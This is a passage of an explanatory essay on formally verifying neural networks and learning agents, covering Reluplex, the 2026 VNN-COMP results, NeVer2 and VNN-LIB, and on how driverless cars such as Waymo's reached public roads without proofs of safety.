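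Some kinds of learning need no new check. If the lander's transmitter breaks and the lander deletes "transmit" from its plan, every remaining sequence of actions was possible before, so the checker has already approved it. Narrowing the conditions on an arrow needs no new check for the same reason. An agent can take this too far, because a plan that permits no actions satisfies every such property. Adding an arrow or widening its conditions creates new sequences and can break either property. Making a rover wait instead of moving on may add no new action and so keep every "never" property, but the rover might wait forever and break an "eventually" property.

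For the risky changes, Gordon wrote faster checks that look mainly at what has changed. In one experiment, three randomly generated agents had 45 states each, or about 91,000 joint states. After a change that widened an arrow, a full check of an "eventually" property took 48 minutes on average. The fastest shortcut took six millionths of a second, about half a billion times less, but half of its verdicts were false alarms. As with NeVer, a "safe" verdict was always right. After a false alarm, an agent can try a different change, and the check is fast enough for it to try many. The method could not handle probabilities or deadlines, both of which are needed for a robot in traffic.

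Pulina and Tacchella had an easier problem in one respect, because their network had stopped learning by the time they verified it. A proof stayed valid as long as nobody changed the weights, so they could wait hours for it. Gordon's agents keep learning in the field, which invalidates earlier proofs, and they need new ones while they work.

In another respect, Gordon had the easier problem, because the agent changes one arrow of a plan that people can read, so they can see which sequences of actions the change adds or removes. Retraining a neural network usually shifts all its weights at once. A network also gives exactly one output for each input, so retraining has to replace a bad output rather than delete it, and may change the outputs for other inputs too. Gordon's rule that deletions are always safe therefore has no counterpart for retraining. A network that kept learning after release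 would need a full new proof after each update, or some other way to show that the old bound still held.

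## Network verification and driverless vehicles, 2015 to 2026

At the time of the interview, methods for verifying a whole network could handle about 20 hidden units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) raised the limit to 300, partly by using networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Pulina and Tacchella had to enclose an S-shaped curve in boxes. This isn't necessary for a ReLU, whose graph is two straight lines that meet at zero. Once a solver knows which side of zero each unit's input is on, the rest is linear arithmetic. But 300 units have 2^300 combinations of sides, or about 2 × 10^90, which is too many to check one by one.

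Reluplex delays choosing between a ReLU's two cases. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints that gives every variable a trial value and then repairs broken constraints one by one. Reluplex uses separate variables for each ReLU's input and output, and temporarily allows values that don't fit the ReLU function. If the input is 0 and the output is 0.5, it may raise the input to 0.5 and then repair any constraints this breaks. It splits the problem into two cases only after it has worked on the same ReLU five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the others. Katz and colleagues also proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no method can be fast on every network.

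Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype's 45 networks took up less than 3 megabytes and could replace a 2-gigabyte lookup table. Each network takes in the distance, directions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict". For 42 of the networks, they proved that "clear of conflict" never gets the best score in a specified range of encounters with another aircraft directly ahead. The proofs took just under eight hours in total. For another property, Reluplex found an input for which a network contradicted the lookup table.

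These proofs are about the advice. Katz and colleagues left it to later work to determine whether an aircraft that follows the advice avoids a collision.

### The 2026 competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verification tools in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. Each case consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related cases. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 16 benchmarks in its main track, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

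The winner, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team led from the University of Illinois. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track cases (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up settled 3,108. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases within the limit of 116 seconds per case. For one of the same properties, Reluplex had taken an average of 2.7 hours per network and timed out on four of the 45 networks.

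Much of the speed comes from using sloping lines as bounds instead of intervals. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). This sum is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately by 1 and gives an upper bound of 2. But over this range the first term is never above the line (x + 1)/2, and the second is never above (1 − x)/2. When the tool adds the two lines, the x's cancel and the bound is exactly 1. If the lines are too loose, the tool splits the problem, for example into x below zero and x above zero, and computes new bounds for each part. This is still abstraction and refinement, but α,β-CROWN refines only where necessary and does the arithmetic on graphics chips.

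The following results are all α,β-CROWN's.

| Network | Property | Cases | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Advice is right throughout a set range of encounters | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Drone controller | The controlled drone is stable | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Power-grid predictor | Predictions break physical limits by no more than a tolerance | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
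| Large image classifier | Small pixel changes do not alter the label | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified object detector | Small pixel changes do not hide the object | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign readers | Small pixel changes do not alter the label | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The large image classifier has 138 million parameters. Its size largely resolves Kuper's complaint about the tiny network of 2010, at least for verification without repair. However, each proof covers only slight variations of one photograph, and some proofs allow only one pixel to change.

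The people who propose benchmarks choose the cases and the time limits, so the 94% doesn't estimate how often verification would succeed in practice. Almost a third of the cases come from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. α,β-CROWN settled all of those cases and 91% of the rest. In that benchmark, a large language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that takes the list as input.

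### What still limits the proofs

Computing time remains a problem even when engineers train a network to be easy to verify. One benchmark in Ladner and colleagues comes from six image classifiers trained this way. Its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 cases for up to 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 were still unsettled. For the worst network, 14% of cases were unsettled.

Such training also lowers accuracy. Two of the six classifiers sort small pictures into ten categories and resist changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range in every pixel. They label about 58% of ordinary pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the correct label survives the changes for only about 35%. With a limit of 2/255, the figures are around 84% and 60 to 66%, still too low for a pedestrian detector in a car.

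The traffic-sign networks, which had not been trained to be easy to verify, did worse under attack. They classified between 82% and 96% of German signs correctly in ordinary tests. No tool verified any of the 45 cases, and α,β-CROWN found a misleading change to the image in 36 of them. That result is still useful to an engineer, who would otherwise have seen only the accuracy on ordinary tests.

Specifying what to prove is a harder problem. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, which is largely why neural networks are used for the task. Researchers therefore usually start from a picture that a person has already labeled and prove that small changes to it leave the network's answer the same. Even a million such proofs would not cover a new pedestrian who looks different from those in the pictures, such as one carrying a mattress.

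The 2026 benchmarks include two attempts to get closer to the physical world. One replaces arbitrary pixel changes with the changes that a moving camera would produce. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 cases, but the movements are only about 0.01 millimeters or 0.00025 degrees. The other uses a second neural network to draw a car at a requested distance, and the property to verify is that the network being tested estimates a distance close to the one requested. This is a real specification of what the picture contains, and the best tools settled 20 of 21 cases. It applies to real roads only to the extent that the drawings look like what a car's camera would record.

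Rounding is another problem because most tools reason about exact real numbers, while computers keep a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot hold 100,000,001. Subtracting before adding gives 1. A network adds up thousands of products, so its output can depend slightly on the order of the additions, which varies between chips and programs.

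An apparent example comes from the competition's benchmark on adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 cases, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, but two other tools each found 17 counterexamples. At least one case therefore has both a proof and a counterexample. The organizers penalized none of the three tools, presumably because the disputed counterexample was within the 0.0001 they allow for rounding in the output.

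An engineer can often deal with rounding error by proving a slightly stricter limit than the car needs. The tool PyRAT can also account for rounding in its proofs. Katz and colleagues only measured the rounding error as Reluplex ran and restored the original figures when the error grew too large. They admitted that this was no guarantee.

Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. On a benchmark of 200 cases about image classifiers, a tool called ACT reported 200 proofs, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be right, but it gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere. The benchmark's proposers had removed most of the cases with known violations and warned that the benchmark might not expose an unreliable tool. In the long term, the organizers want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

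### Tacchella's later work

Tacchella, now a full professor at Genoa, has kept working on the problem with Pulina and younger colleagues. In *NeVer2*, Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2024) describe a successor to the 2010 tool. They meant it for engineers who know their own field but not verification, and it lets them design, train and verify a network in one graphical program. Its most exact method follows the set of possible values through the network and splits the set in two whenever a ReLU's input could be positive or negative. In the worst case, each such ReLU doubles the number of sets.

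In a comparison on 499 cases, NeVer2 settled 332, a similar tool called NNV settled 271, and α,β-CROWN settled 482. Only NeVer2 settled the 15 cases about adaptive cruise control, because the other two tools could not handle those cases' restrictions on the inputs.

The cruise-control networks are closer to Tacchella's delivery car than the robot arm was. Each takes the car's speed, the relative speed of the vehicle ahead and the distance between them, and suggests an acceleration. The group trained three networks, with 30 to 90 neurons, to imitate a controller like those in production cars. One property is an output bound of the 2010 kind: the acceleration must stay between −3 and 1. (One sentence in the 2023 paper that uses this example gives the range as −1 to 3, but the formula has −3 to 1, which makes more sense for a car that has to brake harder than it speeds up.)

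Demarchi and colleagues used NeVer2 to check five properties of three networks, and each network violated all five. A clamp could enforce a bound on acceleration, as Kuper had pointed out about the arm. Still, ordinary training did not make any of the networks meet its specification, even though they were very small, with three inputs and a working controller to copy.

The group's most widely used contribution is probably a file format. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common way to write down a network and the property to be checked, so that researchers can run any tool on any case. VNN-COMP had already adopted an early version. A second version, announced on the vnn-list mailing list in December 2025, can also express properties that compare two networks or two runs of the same one.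 Andrea Gimelli, a doctoral student on the Genoa team, co-wrote the paper about the second version.

The team's website, Neural Verification, also lists SCAn, a statistical code analyzer for the EU project CONVINCE.

### Driverless cars on the road

The car in Tacchella's example came from a Google project that later became the company Waymo. Waymo opened rides without a safety driver to the public in Phoenix in 2020, so his "not any time soon" held for about six years. By November 2026, Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026).

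Fortune also reported Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been. Waymo has an interest in the result, which also depends on the choice of comparable drivers, but the difference is large. There is much less evidence about deaths. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so average drivers would cause only three or four deaths over the same distance.

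An average over many miles can also miss a kind of mistake that has not yet hurt anyone. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, so these incidents would not appear in its injury figures. The company then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix (Carscoops, November 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

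Tacchella and Levitt had raised this problem of unforeseen situations. A proof would have helped only if someone had thought to specify closed lanes and police roadblocks and the car had recognized them.

California's 2018 rules allow driverless vehicles on public roads without a proof of safety. The manufacturer must certify that it has tested the vehicles and is satisfied that they are safe for those roads. In 2023, Waymo published its approach to a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo's evidence includes simulation, tests on closed courses and driving on public roads.

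Formal methods play a smaller part, mostly in simple rules about distance and braking. In 2017, researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, published formulas for the gap a car must keep, given its reaction time and how hard the car ahead might brake. They proved that cars would not collide if everyone followed the rules and each car perceived the others correctly. The rules resemble the run-time monitors that Tacchella expected. Waymo has described similar backups, including a separate collision-avoidance system and a second computer that can bring the car to a safe stop if the main one fails.

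Driverless deliveries have also begun, though few closely match Tacchella's example of a shipping company with its own fleet. In October 2025, Waymo and the delivery company DoorDash announced a service in Phoenix in which customers collect their orders from the car. Neolix comes closer to his example by selling driverless vans to parcel carriers in China. The vans mostly carry parcels between depots and neighborhood stations, so people still carry them the last stretch to the door.

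The technical obstacle has changed the most of the four Tacchella named. Nobody can ensure that a car will never behave hazardously, and California accepted a lower standard. The ethical question remains open. Many passengers are comfortable with the cars, judging by the half a million rides they take each week, but pedestrians never chose to be near them. The cost of safety is easier to spread over a busy taxi service than over parcel deliveries, and even the taxis may not be profitable despite the large number of rides. Waymo has simplified the legal question by both developing the driving system and running the service, but a carrier that bought its own fleet would raise Tacchella's question of who pays again.

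Whether his forecast was right therefore depends on what "convincing" means. Strongly autonomous cars did arrive late, after years of testing, and California withdrew part of their permission to operate when they misbehaved, which looks something like the deterrent he expected. But the case for releasing them rests mainly on testing and records of use, which he had doubted would be enough. The record since then supports the claim that they are safer than human drivers better than it supports the claim that they are "harmless".

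Muehlhauser had asked about autonomous programs as well as robots. Developers rely mainly on their own tests and safety reports when they release general-purpose AI agents, without proving that the agents will behave safely. Outside checks are still being set up. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December.
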